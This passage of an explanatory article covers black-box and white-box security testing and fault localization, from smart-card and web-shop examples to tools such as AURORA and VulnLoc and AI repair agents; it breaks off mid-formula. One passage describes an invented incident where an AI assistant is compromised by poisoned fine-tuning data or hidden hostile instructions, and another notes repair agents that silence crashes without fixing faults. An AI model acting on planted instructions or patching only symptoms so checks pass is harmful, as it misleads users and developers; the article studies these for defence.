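# Black-box and white-box security testing: why an exploit found from outside is hard to fix, in software and in AI systems

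## What testers can see, and why an exploit does not name its cause

Security testing means attacking a system, usually with its owner's consent, to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. In black-box testing, the tester can only give the system inputs and observe its outputs. In white-box testing, the tester can also inspect the internals: the source code and running state of a program, or the numbers inside an AI model. People who test AI systems adopted both terms from software testing.

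A black-box tester tries to find an exploit, an input or sequence of actions that turns a defect into a breach of security, such as a web address that opens another customer's account or a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent. An exploit found from outside proves that the system can fail, but it is much weaker evidence about which part is defective, because different defects can lead to the same visible result. A developer who guesses wrong may close one route and leave others open.

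A *fault* is a defect in the system, and a *failure* is the wrong behaviour that someone can see, such as a crash, a leak or a harmful answer. *Fault localization* means finding the part of the system that contains the fault behind a failure. The *root cause* is the earliest condition whose correction removes the failure on every path that leads to it, not just one, which is a demanding standard.

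### Four kinds of access

Grey-box testing falls between black-box and white-box testing, and gives the tester some internal information but not all of it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adds outside-the-box access, which is information about how the developers built and deployed the system.

| Access | What the tester holds in software | What the tester holds in AI |
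|---|---|---|
| Black-box | A running program, perhaps only over a network | The model's answers |
| Grey-box | The running program and, for example, its coverage: a record of which code ran | The answers and, for example, the probabilities the model gave them |
| White-box | Source code and program state (the values in memory during a run) | Weights (the numbers that training set) and activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer) |
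| Outside-the-box | Design records, documentation, the maker's own test results | Training data, documentation, deployment details, the maker's own test results |

Source code determines an ordinary program's behaviour, but a language model's behaviour lies mostly in its weights. A training process set those weights and no programmer wrote them, so having them is not much like having source code. It therefore makes sense that Casper and colleagues class an AI system's source code as outside-the-box access, along with its training data. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) concentrates on methods for black-box models partly because the internal information of such complicated networks is hard to use, even for someone who has it.

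Papers also define these levels of access differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning (further training on the tester's own examples) as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues reserve it for white-box access or something very close to it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) excludes training data from white-box access, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, include it. They define a grey-box investigator as someone who has the server logs and the system's standing instructions but not the model. A "grey-box" result could therefore come from reading output probabilities or from reading log files, and these support quite different conclusions.

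Outside testers mostly work with black-box access, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes as typical of current third-party evaluations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors should have at least this access, because queries yield concrete evidence about the system being audited, and the answers reflect what it would do in practice.

Casper and colleagues, arguing for deeper access, say that a black-box tester cannot study a system's components separately. Of black-box testing's drawbacks, this one matters most for repair. An AI product may have an input filter, a model and an output filter, which an outside tester can generally test only as a whole. This limit doesn't always apply, because the black-box level that Charnock and colleagues describe can include permission to switch off the safety filters. A tester with that permission can run the same prompt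 with and without the filters to learn whether a refusal came from a filter or the model, without looking inside either.

### From fault to failure

A fault can go unnoticed in a program for years. According to Voas and Miller's *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research* (around 1992), a fault causes a failure if and only if three things happen in order: an input makes the program execute the faulty code, the execution puts the program's data in a wrong state, and the wrong data spreads to an output. Voas (1992), in *PIE*, named a technique after these conditions (propagation, infection, execution) that estimates the probability of each.

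To estimate execution, the technique runs the program on random inputs and counts how often a given location in the code is executed. For infection, it makes a small change to the code at that location and counts how often the data afterwards differ. For propagation, it overwrites a variable while the program is running and checks whether the output changes. In Voas and Miller's infection example, 345 of 1,000 executions of an altered location leave different data, so the estimate is 0.345. In their propagation example, 3 of 10 overwritten values affect the output, so the estimate is 0.3.

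Suppose both figures belong to one location, and that half of all inputs reach it, once each. A fault there would then cause a failure in about one run in twenty (0.5 × 0.345 × 0.3 ≈ 0.05). In another 12% of runs, the program would execute the fault and corrupt the data but still produce the right output. Voas and Miller call the error in such a run "cancelled". A tester who sees only outputs cannot tell that it happened.

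Errors cancel most easily where a program maps many possible inputs to few possible outputs, as when it divides a large number by a small one and keeps only the remainder. Experiments with Voas and Miller's analysis tool suggested that faults in such code are more likely to escape testing. Faults there are also harder to trace, because if many internal states lead to the same output, someone who sees only the output cannot tell which one occurred.

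### Detecting, locating, repairing, checking

A developer who receives a report of a failure has to trace this chain backwards. Fixing the vulnerability involves four tasks: detecting the failure, locating the fault that caused it, repairing the fault, and checking the repair.

Black-box testing is good at detecting faults. It also helps check a repair, since the tester can replay the exploit afterward, although a replay that no longer works is evidence about only one path. It helps least with locating the fault. Voas and Miller observe that debugging is easiest when a fault makes the software fail often, because each failure provides new information about the fault, and that the hardest faults are those that rarely cause a failure. But an exploit may work every time and still be hard to trace, because repeated successes add almost no new information if they all follow the same path.

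It is possible to skip localization and simply block the input that did the harm. As an emergency measure that may well be right. The fault is still there afterwards, and whether an attacker can reach it by another route is something the developer does not know. (An exploit that does reach the same or a closely related fault by another route is called a *variant*.)

### Two observability problems

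Observability usually means how well an observer can work out a system's internal state from what is visible. Poor observability causes problems for security testers in two situations, which need different remedies.

Potter and McGraw (2004), in *Software security testing*, used the phrase "observability problem" to describe how a security test can disturb a program without producing a visible exploit. The tester then has to analyse the odd result to find out whether it matters. Their example was a set of smart cards, payment cards with a small computer on board. Most of the cards passed every functional security test, but every card failed in some way when the testers loaded deliberately hostile applications onto it. Some of the failures pointed directly to critical vulnerabilities. Others were less specific, and the testers had to explore further before they knew how secure the card was.

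One group of those tests attacked transactions. The testers aborted transactions, left them uncommitted, filled their buffers, and nested one inside another, which the specification forbids. On a card that stores money, bad handling of such cases could let an attacker roll back the card's value counter and still keep the goods. Several real cards failed some of these tests, and the vendors, who had the code, corrected it before release. The testers also had outside-the-box information, because they had derived their attacks from a risk analysis of the design documents.

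In the other situation, the tester can see the exploit but not where the fault is. ADTmag's *Fortify Tracer Shines a Light in the Black Box* (2006) also quotes McGraw on this, comparing a black-box test to Luke Skywalker's shot into the Death Star: "It blows up, but you don't really know why." His point is fair, though he had an interest in stressing it because he sat on the advisory board of Fortify, the company whose diagnostic tool the article covered. A more sensitive detector helps with the odd result on the smart card, but it doesn't help a tester find the cause of a failure that is already visible. In a large program, the crash may also come long after the corruption that caused it.

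In control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, a system is observable if measurements of its inputs and outputs uniquely determine its initial state (Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*). Programmers often deliberately limit this kind of visibility in software, because good style has each module hide its inner workings from the others. Voas and Miller accept that hiding reduces errors at the interfaces, but recommend that modules expose as much of their internal state as is practical, since a fault may show up there that testing would otherwise miss.

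### An order for minus one lamp

Suppose a tester orders −1 lamps at $20 each from a web shop, and the shop pays the tester $20. MITRE's *CWE-1284*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, contains a few lines of code that would do this. The code multiplies the quantity by the price and charges the customer the total. If the quantity is −1, the total is −$20, so the shop pays the customer $20.

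In this example, three components handle the order. A form in the customer's browser collects the quantity and sends it to the shop as text. A parser on the shop's server turns the text into a number, and a price calculation then determines what to charge. A fault in any of the three could explain the payment.

The form may be missing a check, so that −1 passes through and the other two components process it correctly. Or the form may replace the −1 with a blank, but the parser returns −1 whenever it finds no number (programmers often use −1 to mean "nothing here"), and the calculation treats that code as a quantity. Or the form may send a blank, which the parser correctly reads as zero, but the calculation treats a line with zero lamps as a cancelled purchase and refunds the price.

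| Location of the fault | Text leaving the form | Number leaving the parser | Amount charged | A route that remains if the form refuses −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | −1 | −1 | −$20 | Send −1 straight to the server, without the form |
| Parser | blank | −1 | −$20 | Leave the quantity box empty |
| Price calculation | blank | 0 | −$20 | Order zero lamps |

The three cases look identical from outside because a tester sees only that −1 goes in and $20 comes out. A developer who has only the exploit will probably make the form refuse −1. In all three cases, this stops the replayed exploit but leaves the route in the last column open. The form is also a bad place for the only check, because it runs on the customer's machine and an attacker can bypass it.

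Logging the data that enters and leaves the parser during one run is enough to locate the fault. If −1 goes in, the form failed to reject it. If a blank goes in and −1 comes out, the fault is in the parser, and if a blank goes in and zero comes out, it is in the calculation. Someone may still have to consult the design records, since refunding a line with zero lamps could be correct for orders that the customer has already paid for.

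A black-box tester could also find the cause with two well-chosen orders. The first leaves the box empty, which yields money if the parser or the calculation is at fault. If the form is at fault, it yields none, because a sound parser reads a blank as zero and a sound calculation charges nothing for zero lamps. The second order sends a zero straight to the server, which shows whether the parser or the calculation is at fault. But the tester has to think of the three explanations before choosing these orders, and that is much easier when the components are visible.

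Real shop software has had faults of this kind. OSV's *GHSA-w8rc-pgxq-x2cj*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, reports that the shop program Shopizer accepted negative quantities both through its web pages and through its API, the interface that other programs use. The patch added a check on the server that sets a negative quantity to 1; a check in the order form would have left the API open. In Vvveb, a program for building websites and shops, the check was missing where a customer adds an item to the cart. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44826* (2026), this made the line total, the subtotal, the taxes and the grand total negative. GCVE's *CVE-2026-44826* says the merchant saw an order in the database with a negative total, which is several computations away from the fault. MITRE notes that quantities tend to appear in many places in the code, so a developer who starts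 from the stored order may have to check a fair number of them.

Harmful behaviour in an AI system can have even more causes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe an invented incident in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorized transaction. They list five plausible causes: poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data, a corrupted entry in the assistant's document store, hostile instructions hidden in text it reads, an update to the model, or a weakness in the checks on its use of tools. A regulator with black-box access can show that the harmful behaviour is systematic, but cannot tell whether the cause lies in the model or in its inputs. The firm, which has the logs and the document store, finds that the suspect entry does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the recorded checks ran as configured. Only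 the model's provider can trace the behaviour to poisoned training examples, and it needs both the training data and the weights to do so.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun made up these findings to illustrate their framework, so the example is not evidence that such tracing works on a real model. They caution that the tracing methods are often approximate in large models and give indications rather than proof.

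### How many tests a search takes

A test with two possible results, pass or fail, can at best halve the list of suspects. Ten such tests distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases, so a developer with 1,024 candidate places needs at least ten yes-or-no answers to get down to one. (The shop had three candidates, which is more than one answer can separate, hence the two orders.)

At least ten tests are needed, and ten are enough only if each test splits the remaining candidates evenly. If each test can rule out only one place, the worst case takes 1,023 tests. Repeating the original exploit rules out none, because every place on the list could explain it.

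A program's failure rate can narrow down where a fault might be before anyone runs a new test. Voas and Morell (1990), in *Propagation and infection analysis (PIA) applied to debugging*, used estimates of infection and propagation to look for locations where a fault would produce roughly the program's actual failure rate. If a fault causes one run in twenty to fail, it is unlikely to be in a location where almost every error reaches the output, unless few inputs reach that location. The method leaves fewer places to check by hand, but it does not identify the fault by itself.

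An execution trace, a record of what a program did and what values it held along the way, gives more information per run. Suppose the 1,024 places execute one after another, the error persists once it arises, and the developer can compare the data with the correct values at 31 evenly spaced points. One run narrows the search to 32 consecutive places. A second run, with the 31 points moved inside that stretch, locates the error. If the developer could check the data after every place, one run would be enough.

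All of this assumes that the developer knows the correct values. Developers usually get them by recording a fault-free execution, the "golden run", and treating any deviation from it as a spreading error (Winter et al., 2023). This works well for a program that does the same thing every time. When chance or timing affects the execution, two fault-free runs can differ, and the comparison may flag errors that are not there. AI systems often have this problem. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that a replay may depend on the model version, the random seed, the contents of the document store and the state of any tools, and that a provider can update the model without telling anyone between the incident and the investigation.

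## Tracing a crash in the mruby interpreter to its cause

Many crashes that developers have to explain come from fuzzing, automated testing that feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs to make it fail. A fuzzer provides an input that crashes the program, but it doesn't provide a golden run to compare the crash with. *AURORA* (Blazytko, Schlögel and colleagues, 2020) describes a crash of this kind in mruby, an interpreter for the programming language Ruby. An expert needed several days to find the fault. The paper's tool, also called AURORA, finds it automatically, or at least includes it in a short list of possible causes.

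### A length read as an address

The script that crashes mruby has two lines. The first, `NotImplementedError = String`, redefines an exception type (a kind of object that Ruby creates to report an error) as an ordinary string. The second, `Module.constants`, calls a function that exists in mruby only as a stub, so mruby tries to report a NotImplementedError.

Because of the first line, mruby creates a string instead of an exception and passes it to the code that handles exceptions. That code never checks the type of the object it receives. It attaches the message "Module.constants not implemented", which is 32 characters long, and starts to add debugging information. This requires a table, and every exception object holds the table's address at a fixed position. In a string object, that position holds the length of the text, so mruby tries to read memory at address 32, which is illegal,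 and crashes.

Programmers call this type confusion. Most of the code involved works correctly, including the code that creates the string and the code that records its length. The fault is a missing check, which the developers added.

### Where the usual tools stop

A debugger, which lets a programmer inspect a program's state, shows how mruby crashed. mruby loaded the number 32 into a register (one of the processor's few built-in storage slots) and used it as an address. The list of active functions shows that mruby was raising an exception at the time. To learn why the register held 32, the analyst has to trace the interpreter's code backwards by hand.

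A memory sanitizer adds checks to a program, usually during compilation, so that the program stops at an illegal memory access even if the access would not have crashed it. AddressSanitizer, for example, marks the memory around each allocated block, and memory the program has already freed, as off limits. In readelf, a tool that displays the structure of program files, a corrupted file can make the program reserve one byte and then write a larger record there. The write destroys nothing crucial, so readelf normally keeps running, and only the sanitizer exposes the fault. But in mruby, nothing before the crash fails the sanitizer's checks, so the sanitizer stops the program at the same instruction as the debugger does.

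Backward data tracing follows a bad value back through the instructions that produced it. In the mruby crash, the trace ends in the code that constructs the string. It does not reveal the missing check, because a check that never ran did not produce or change any value.

Even where a trail exists, it can be very long. *FirmRCA* (2024), a paper on firmware (the software built into devices), describes a crash whose root cause lay 42,177 instructions earlier, more than half the length of the recorded run. Over that distance, an analysis tool often cannot determine whether two instructions used the same memory, which can lead to incorrect fixes.

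The analyst could also vary the script. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, has a mode for this, but it tends to turn `String` into something like `Stringgg`, which is not a type. A fuzzer that uses Ruby's grammar could substitute `Hash`, another valid type, and mruby would then crash at a later point. Comparing the two crashes suggests that the exception's type matters. The `Hash` script is also a variant that a patch would miss if it blocked only strings.

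### Comparing runs that crash with runs that do not

AURORA uses statistical fault localization, which runs a program on many inputs and looks for places in the code where its behaviour correlates with failure. The developer only needs to know how the values in crashing runs differ from those in harmless ones, not what the correct values are.

First, AFL repeatedly alters the crashing input. It further alters the versions that still crash, and AURORA saves the others as a non-crashing set. For the mruby bug, this took 12 hours and produced 1,928 crashing and 4,063 non-crashing inputs.

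AURORA then runs every input and records, for each machine instruction, the smallest and largest values it wrote to registers or memory and which instructions ran next. Keeping only the extremes makes the record much smaller, since a loop may execute the same instruction millions of times. This loses some information, but in the bugs that Blazytko and colleagues studied, the values behind a crash usually showed up as a minimum or a maximum.

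AURORA uses these records to build *predicates*, simple statements about one instruction that are true or false in a given run, such as "the smallest value written here is below 17" or "the program jumped from here to there". For each instruction, it tests around 1,000 predicates and keeps the one that best separates the crashing runs from the others.

To score a predicate, AURORA treats it as a prediction: if it is true, the run should crash. Let C_t and C_f be the numbers of crashing runs that it predicts correctly and incorrectly, and N_t and N_f the same for non-crashing runs. The estimated error rate is

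θ̂ = ½ × [C_f / (C_f + C_t) + N_f / (N_f + N_t)]

and the score is

score = 2 × |θ̂ − 0.5|.

The formula averages the error rates of the two groups so that the larger group doesn't dominate. With the mruby inputs, a useless predicate that is never true would be right about 68% of the time, because most of the runs don't crash. But its error rates in the two groups are 1 and 0, so θ̂ is 0.5 and the score is 0. A predicate that is always wrong has a θ̂ of 1 and gets the full score, because AURORA uses its opposite, which is always right.

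Many predicates have the form "the value is below c", and AURORA has to choose c. It only needs to try observed values, because every c between two neighbouring observations splits the runs in the same way. In an example from Blazytko and colleagues, two crashing runs have the values 8 and 15, and two non-crashing runs have 4,194,900 and 4,194,932 (converted here from hexadecimal).

| c | Crashing runs predicted wrongly | Non-crashing runs predicted wrongly | θ̂ | Score |
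|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 4,194,900 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4,194,932 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The third candidate separates the runs perfectly, so AURORA keeps "below 4,194,900". (For the second candidate, Blazytko and colleagues print a θ̂ of 0.75, but their formula appears to give 0.25. The score is 0.5 either way, since both numbers are equally far from 0.5. They stop at the third candidate; the last row applies the same formula.)

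AURORA discards every predicate that scores below 0.9 and sorts the rest by score. It breaks ties by how early each predicate becomes true, on average, across the crashing runs, because a cause comes before its effects.

For mruby, all of the top 50 predicates were related to the bug. The one at the site of the missing check is true when the smallest value in a certain register is below 17. mruby represents types as numbers, with 16 for a string and 18 for an exception. AURORA had therefore identified that the object had the wrong type, without being given any information about types.

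That predicate came 33rd on the list, and its line of source code came 15th, since one line can produce several instructions. The predicates at the top described the garbage collector, the part of mruby that frees memory no longer in use. It was freeing the original NotImplementedError class, which almost never happens in an ordinary run. This coincides with the crash because the redefinition causes both, but changing the garbage collector would not have fixed the bug. An analyst would still have to read 14 other lines and rule each out as the place for a fix.

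### Results on 25 bugs

Blazytko and colleagues tested AURORA on 25 known bugs and compared its lists with the developers' own fixes. One bug, in the assembler NASM, had no single faulty place, and the developers had removed it by rewriting 500 lines across 20 files. For 16 of the other 24, an analyst reading down the list would reach the fixed line in fewer than ten lines of source code, and for eight it was the first line. These counts slightly overstate how well the lists would work in practice, because they assume that the analyst recognizes the right line on reaching it, and someone with a new bug has no patch to compare it with.

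| Bug | Most instructions between fix and crash | Average | Source lines to read | Unrelated predicates in the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| screen, heap overflow | 28,289,736 | 127,459 | 16 | 0 (only 30 listed) |
| mruby, type confusion | 253,173 | 2,154 | 15 | 0 |
| Python, type confusion | 800 | 498 | 141 | 43 |
| Sleuthkit, use of freed memory | 199 | 197 | 2 | 2 |

A long distance between fault and crash did not necessarily make a bug hard to trace with AURORA. In screen, a terminal session manager, up to 28 million instructions separated the fix from the crash, but the analyst would have had to read only 16 lines. In the Python bug, the distance was at most 800 instructions, but the analyst would have had to read 141 lines.

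The difference comes mostly from false positives, which are predicates that separate the two sets of runs but have nothing to do with the bug. Of the 43 in the Python list, 40 concerned memory management. Across all 25 bugs, about a sixth of the listed predicates were false positives, and roughly half of the bugs had none. Blazytko and colleagues attribute many of them to inputs that were too similar. For instance, if the harmless runs happen to allocate less memory, memory allocation will look related to the bug. The quality of the results therefore depends heavily on the fuzzer, and AFL is not good at generating valid Python or Ruby.

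AURORA also can't analyse a crash unless it can reproduce it, which rules out many faults that depend on timing. A full analysis took up to 17 hours, most of it fuzzing, but that seems better than using several days of an expert's time.

AURORA requires a record of what the processor does during a run, but not source code, so partial white-box access is enough. A customer with only a closed-source program on their own machine could do much of this analysis. However, for 13 of the 25 bugs, the fuzzing stage used a version of the program compiled with a sanitizer, which normally requires source code. An analyst who cannot look up mruby's list of types would also learn little from "below 17".

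### Many crashes, one fault

A fuzzer often finds hundreds of inputs that reach the same fault by different paths. Treating each one as a new bug wastes a lot of time, so developers usually group crashes by which code ran, or by the last few entries in the list of active functions, and investigate one crash per group. Blazytko and colleagues cite experiments in which such methods produced far too many groups and also put different bugs into the same group. The second error is more dangerous because a developer who fixes one bug may close the reports on another that is still there.

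They suggest grouping crashes by cause. A developer would take one crash, find the predicate that explains it, and group it with every other crash for which that predicate is true, then repeat this with the remaining crashes. The idea is attractive, but they did not test it, and it can only work as well as the predicate it starts from.

### Recording less

Later tools also compare runs, but record different information or obtain the runs differently. *Localizing Vulnerabilities Statistically From One Exploit* (Shen, Kolluri and colleagues, 2021) presents VulnLoc, which also works without source code and records only which branches a program takes. A branch is a point where the program can continue in one of two ways. VulnLoc gives each branch two scores. *Necessity* is the probability that a run takes the branch, given that the exploit succeeds. *Sufficiency* is the probability that the exploit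 succeeds, given that the run takes the branch.

A good place for a patch is a branch with both high necessity and high sufficiency. Suppose that 100 runs crash and 900 do not. A branch that every run takes has a necessity of 1 but a sufficiency of only 0.1, and blocking it would stop all the crashes along with everything else the program does. If only ten runs take a branch, and all ten crash, its sufficiency is 1 but its necessity is 0.1. Blocking that branch would not affect the harmless runs, but 90 of the 100 crashes would remain.

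Both scores depend on which inputs the tool tries. VulnLoc therefore follows the exploit's path one branch at a time. At each branch, it keeps the parts of the input that brought the program there unchanged and changes the rest, so that some runs stay on the path and others leave it.

One of the bugs, in the image library LibTIFF, shows why the point where a program crashes can be a bad place for a fix. A decoding function writes past the end of its buffer and damages the neighbouring block of memory. The program crashes later, when a different function tries to free that block. Many parts of the library use this second function, and it cannot check whether the address it receives is valid, so changing it would affect harmless uses too. The developers instead added a size check before the write.

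Shen and colleagues tested VulnLoc on 43 published vulnerabilities in programs of 10,000 to 2 million lines. A search took around four hours. For about 88% of the vulnerabilities, at least one of VulnLoc's top five locations was correct. They counted a location as correct if a developer could fix the bug in the code just before or after the branch, so VulnLoc did not have to find the exact line. Still, this is a strong result for a tool that uses neither source code nor the values in memory.

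### Changing the program's state directly

*BENZENE* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2024) starts from the weakness that the Python bug exposed, which is that useful harmless runs are hard to produce. Its main example is an image function in PHP, a language for websites. The function reserves 40 bytes of memory for each colour in an image. The exploit declares one colour but uses colour number 128, so the function writes outside the memory it reserved.

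To get a harmless run from this exploit, a fuzzer would have to generate valid PHP that declares enough colours. BENZENE instead changes the number in the register from 1 to 255 while PHP is running, and the program then finishes normally. Such a change can put the program into a state that no real input could produce. Park and colleagues accept this because they only want to know which conditions the crash depends on. BENZENE then prioritises the harmless runs whose paths through the code were most similar to that of the crash.

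BENZENE located the root cause in 93.3% of 60 vulnerabilities, again without source code. Both tools could process 46 bugs. BENZENE placed a correct predicate among its top 50 for 44 of them, and AURORA did so for 29. The comparison puts AURORA at some disadvantage, because Park and colleagues gave its fuzzer at most six hours per bug, while Blazytko and colleagues had allowed 12 for programs with complicated input languages. Twelve of AURORA's 17 failures were due to too few useful non-crashing runs, and more time might have prevented some of them.

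The mruby bug is one of the two that BENZENE missed. AURORA found it again, this time ranking it 29th. Park and colleagues attribute BENZENE's failures mainly to state changes that did not prevent the crash, for example because several places would have had to change at once. That may well have happened here, since overwriting the type number 16 with 18 would not turn the rest of the string into an exception.

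### Following a fault through the Linux kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and many tasks run in it at the same time and share data. *KernelDiag* (2026), which proposes AI agents for diagnosing Linux kernel crashes, describes reconstructing how a fault spread as still largely manual and error-prone.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *KernelRCA* that a ranked list of suspicious places is not enough for such a system, because the analyst still has to work out how the places are connected. Their tool instead reports a chain of events. It needs the kernel's source code and a program that triggers the crash, but no harmless runs. It records the tasks that the triggering program starts, directly or indirectly, and reconstructs which function called which and where each value came from. It then marks suspicious events, such as a read from uninitialized memory, and looks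 for the path to the crash with the most of them.

One bug that KernelRCA traced resembles the one in mruby. A program's fifth request to the kernel stores the address of one type of record, and its eighth request reads that address back as if it pointed to another type. The kernel then reads past the end of the record, finds a meaningless address there, and crashes when it uses that address. Backward tracing works here because the misread record supplies the bad address, so following the data back from the crash leads to the mistake. KernelRCA also compares the types at each step, so it can identify the type confusion as the origin of the crash.

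Gu and colleagues drew 100 kernel bugs at random from 306 candidates, all with published programs that trigger them, and spent three weeks trying to reproduce them. They reproduced 65, and the diagnostic tool KernelRCA correctly diagnosed 54 of those. Evidently, a published exploit doesn't always work for others, and KernelRCA needs a working one to trace the bug.

In 26 of the 54 cases, the chain included an instruction that the developers' patch changed, compared with 14 for the standard crash reports. But a chain usually contains more instructions than a crash report, so it has more chances to include one that the patch changed.

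They also asked kernel specialists whether the chains helped. They invited 27 people and 19 answered. Of those 19, 15 had worked with the Linux kernel for three years or less. Each participant saw three of the study's 18 bugs. For each one, they read the standard crash report and rated their understanding of the root cause on a five-level scale, then read the chain and rated their understanding again. The average rating rose from 2.28 to 3.70.

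The improvement was largest for bugs where the crash report gave little more than the crash location and a meaningless address. It was small for three other bugs, where participants also needed to know how the affected part of the kernel worked.

Everyone saw the crash report first, so some of the gain could come from spending more time on the bug. A comparison group that read the crash report twice would have shown how much. The participants also rated themselves, and nobody checked whether they had the cause right.

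The study provides even less evidence about repair, because its tasks did not include writing a patch. Sixteen participants said the chain pointed them to important places in the code, and one said they had learned how to fix the bug.

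## What helps a developer more: the flaw's location or an attack to replay

A developer who knows where a fault is should be able to fix it sooner, as companies that sell tools for looking inside programs have long argued. In 2006, Fortify Software sponsored a report on black-box tests of web applications. According to ADTmag, the tests generally reached less than half of the security-critical places in the code and failed to pinpoint the vulnerabilities. Barmak Meftah, a vice president at Fortify, complained that developers learned they had failed a test but got "little code-level information" about why or where.

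Fortify sold white-box tools and had used one to collect the report's data. Meftah may still have been right, but neither finding shows that developers fix more flaws, or fix them faster, when they know the line of code.

### Twelve students and two blogging systems

In *Static Analysis and Penetration Testing from the Perspective of Maintenance Teams* (2016), Ceccato and Scandariato describe what they believed was the first controlled experiment on this question. They compared reports from static analysis, which examines source code without running it, with reports from penetration testing, which here meant attacking a running system from outside.

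A common vulnerability occurs when a web application looks up a user by inserting whatever the visitor typed into a database command. A visitor who types `myUserId; DROP TABLE Suppliers` can make the database delete its table of suppliers. A static-analysis report gives the line of code with the unsafe command, while a penetration-test report gives the web address and the text to enter there, so the developer can repeat the attack.

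The participants were 12 master's students taking a course in security testing at the University of Trento. They worked on Pebble and Roller, two blogging systems written in Java, each with around 60,000 lines of code. Ceccato and Scandariato chose two known vulnerabilities in each system that both a static analysis tool and a penetration testing tool had found. The static analysis tool was Fortify's source code analyser, by then an HP product, and the penetration testing tool was Burp Suite.

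In the first session, half the students fixed Pebble with static-analysis reports and the other half with penetration-test reports. In the second session, they worked on Roller and swapped report types. One of the researchers read each fix and ran a test to see whether the vulnerability was gone.

| System | Correct fixes, static analysis | Correct fixes, penetration test | Correct fixes per hour, static analysis | Correct fixes per hour, penetration test |
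|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pebble | 5 of 12 | 2 of 10 | 1.19 | 0.22 |
| Roller | 3 of 6 | 8 of 8 | 0.81 | 2.81 |

On Roller, students with penetration-test reports fixed every vulnerability they worked on and were more than three times as productive as those with static-analysis reports. The productivity difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in fifty). The difference in correct fixes just missed significance (p ≈ 0.055). On Pebble, students with static-analysis reports did better, but neither difference was significant.

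Ceccato and Scandariato think the penetration-test reports helped because they contained a working attack. With the attack, a developer can watch the exploit happen instead of having to work it out from a line number, and can run it again after the repair to see whether the attack still works.

The students' own impressions were different. Of the eight who filled in a questionnaire at the end, six found the cause of a vulnerability easier to understand from the static-analysis report. In their comments, they said it helped them find the code that needed fixing. But when asked which report made it easier to come up with a fix, two chose static analysis, two chose penetration testing and four were undecided. Knowing the location seems to have helped the students understand the flaw, but it is much less clear that it helped them repair it.

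### How far to trust the result

The experiment had only 12 students, and many did not finish it. With two vulnerabilities per system, the researchers should have received 24 fixes for each system, but they got 22 for Pebble and only 14 for Roller. They suspect that the weakest students found the first session too hard and skipped the second.

The Roller result may also have a cause other than the type of report. The students who got eight out of eight came from the half that had already done better on Pebble, before the two halves swapped report types. Over both sessions, that half produced 13 correct fixes out of 20, and the other half 5 out of 16. The stronger half may have had better students, or, as Ceccato and Scandariato suggest, practice with static-analysis reports may have prepared students to use penetration-test reports later. The data don't show which explanation is right.

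Most of the difference disappears when the two systems are combined, with 8 of 18 fixes correct using static analysis and 10 of 18 using penetration testing. In a regression that controlled for the system, task order and the students' experience, the type of report had no significant effect on correctness or productivity. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that an attack helps more than a location, and somewhat better evidence against the assumption that a location is obviously more helpful.

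The study did not test working without internal access, because every student had the source code and could run the system on their own computer. Students with a penetration-test report could follow the malicious text through the program to the faulty line. Without the source code, they could not have written any of these fixes.

The experiment also did not cover finding vulnerabilities or ruling out false alarms. Ceccato and Scandariato cite an earlier study with nine students, in which static analysis produced more correct findings per hour than penetration testing. A team could reasonably use static analysis to find a flaw and still want an attack to replay before fixing it.

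### Why repair agents silence the crash

Some AI systems now write patches. A typical repair agent receives the source code, a crash report and the input that caused the crash. It edits the code, compiles it, replays the input and runs the project's tests, repeating these steps until everything passes. Such an agent always has an attack to replay, so the remaining question is how much evidence of the flaw's location helps it.

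Any edit that stops the crash and passes the tests ends the loop, even if the fault remains. The easiest place to make such an edit is where the program crashed. *Orion* (Bazalii and Fleischer, 2025) also points out that one fault can cause several kinds of crash. If a program frees a block of memory but keeps the old address, it may later use the block or free it again, and an agent that guards against one of these errors has not prevented the other.

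*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) examines 24 bugs that an earlier agent, PatchAgent, failed to repair in ten attempts each. For nine of them, PatchAgent never looked at the place that the developers changed in their own fix. For another nine, it looked at the right line, but then read more code and edited somewhere else. For the last six, it stayed at the right line, but its patches did not compile or did not stop the crash. Finding the right location was therefore only part of the difficulty, because PatchAgent also had to stick with that location as it read more code.

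The same thing happened to Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, with a bug in the audio library libsndfile. A WAV file specifies the size of its blocks of sound data. After a short header, each block should contain a multiple of 4 bytes per channel, so a multiple of 8 for stereo. The decoder relies on this, but no code checks it. If a stereo file specifies 12 bytes of data per block, the decoder processes the first 8, starts on another 8, and runs past the end of its buffer.

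Codex worked out that the program should reject files with an invalid block size when it opens them. After reading several related functions, it instead added checks inside the decoding loop to prevent writes past the end of the buffer. These checks stop the crash, but the program still accepts the invalid files.

### Ranking the evidence before editing

Wang and colleagues built an agent called Kumushi that gathers evidence about the flaw's location before it edits any code. Like AURORA, it first spends hours (12 in this case) generating more crashing inputs from the original one, but it does not compare them with harmless runs. It records which functions ran before each crash, then adds the functions listed in the crash report and others connected to them in the source code.

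This yields far too many functions to read, so Kumushi scores them. Each piece of evidence has a weight that depends on the type of crash, and Kumushi groups related evidence into families. If w₁ is the largest weight in a family and w₂, w₃ and so on are the others, the family's score is

s = min(c, w₁ + α × (w₂ + w₃ + …))

where α is less than 1 and c is the most that the family can contribute. The function's total score is

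score = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

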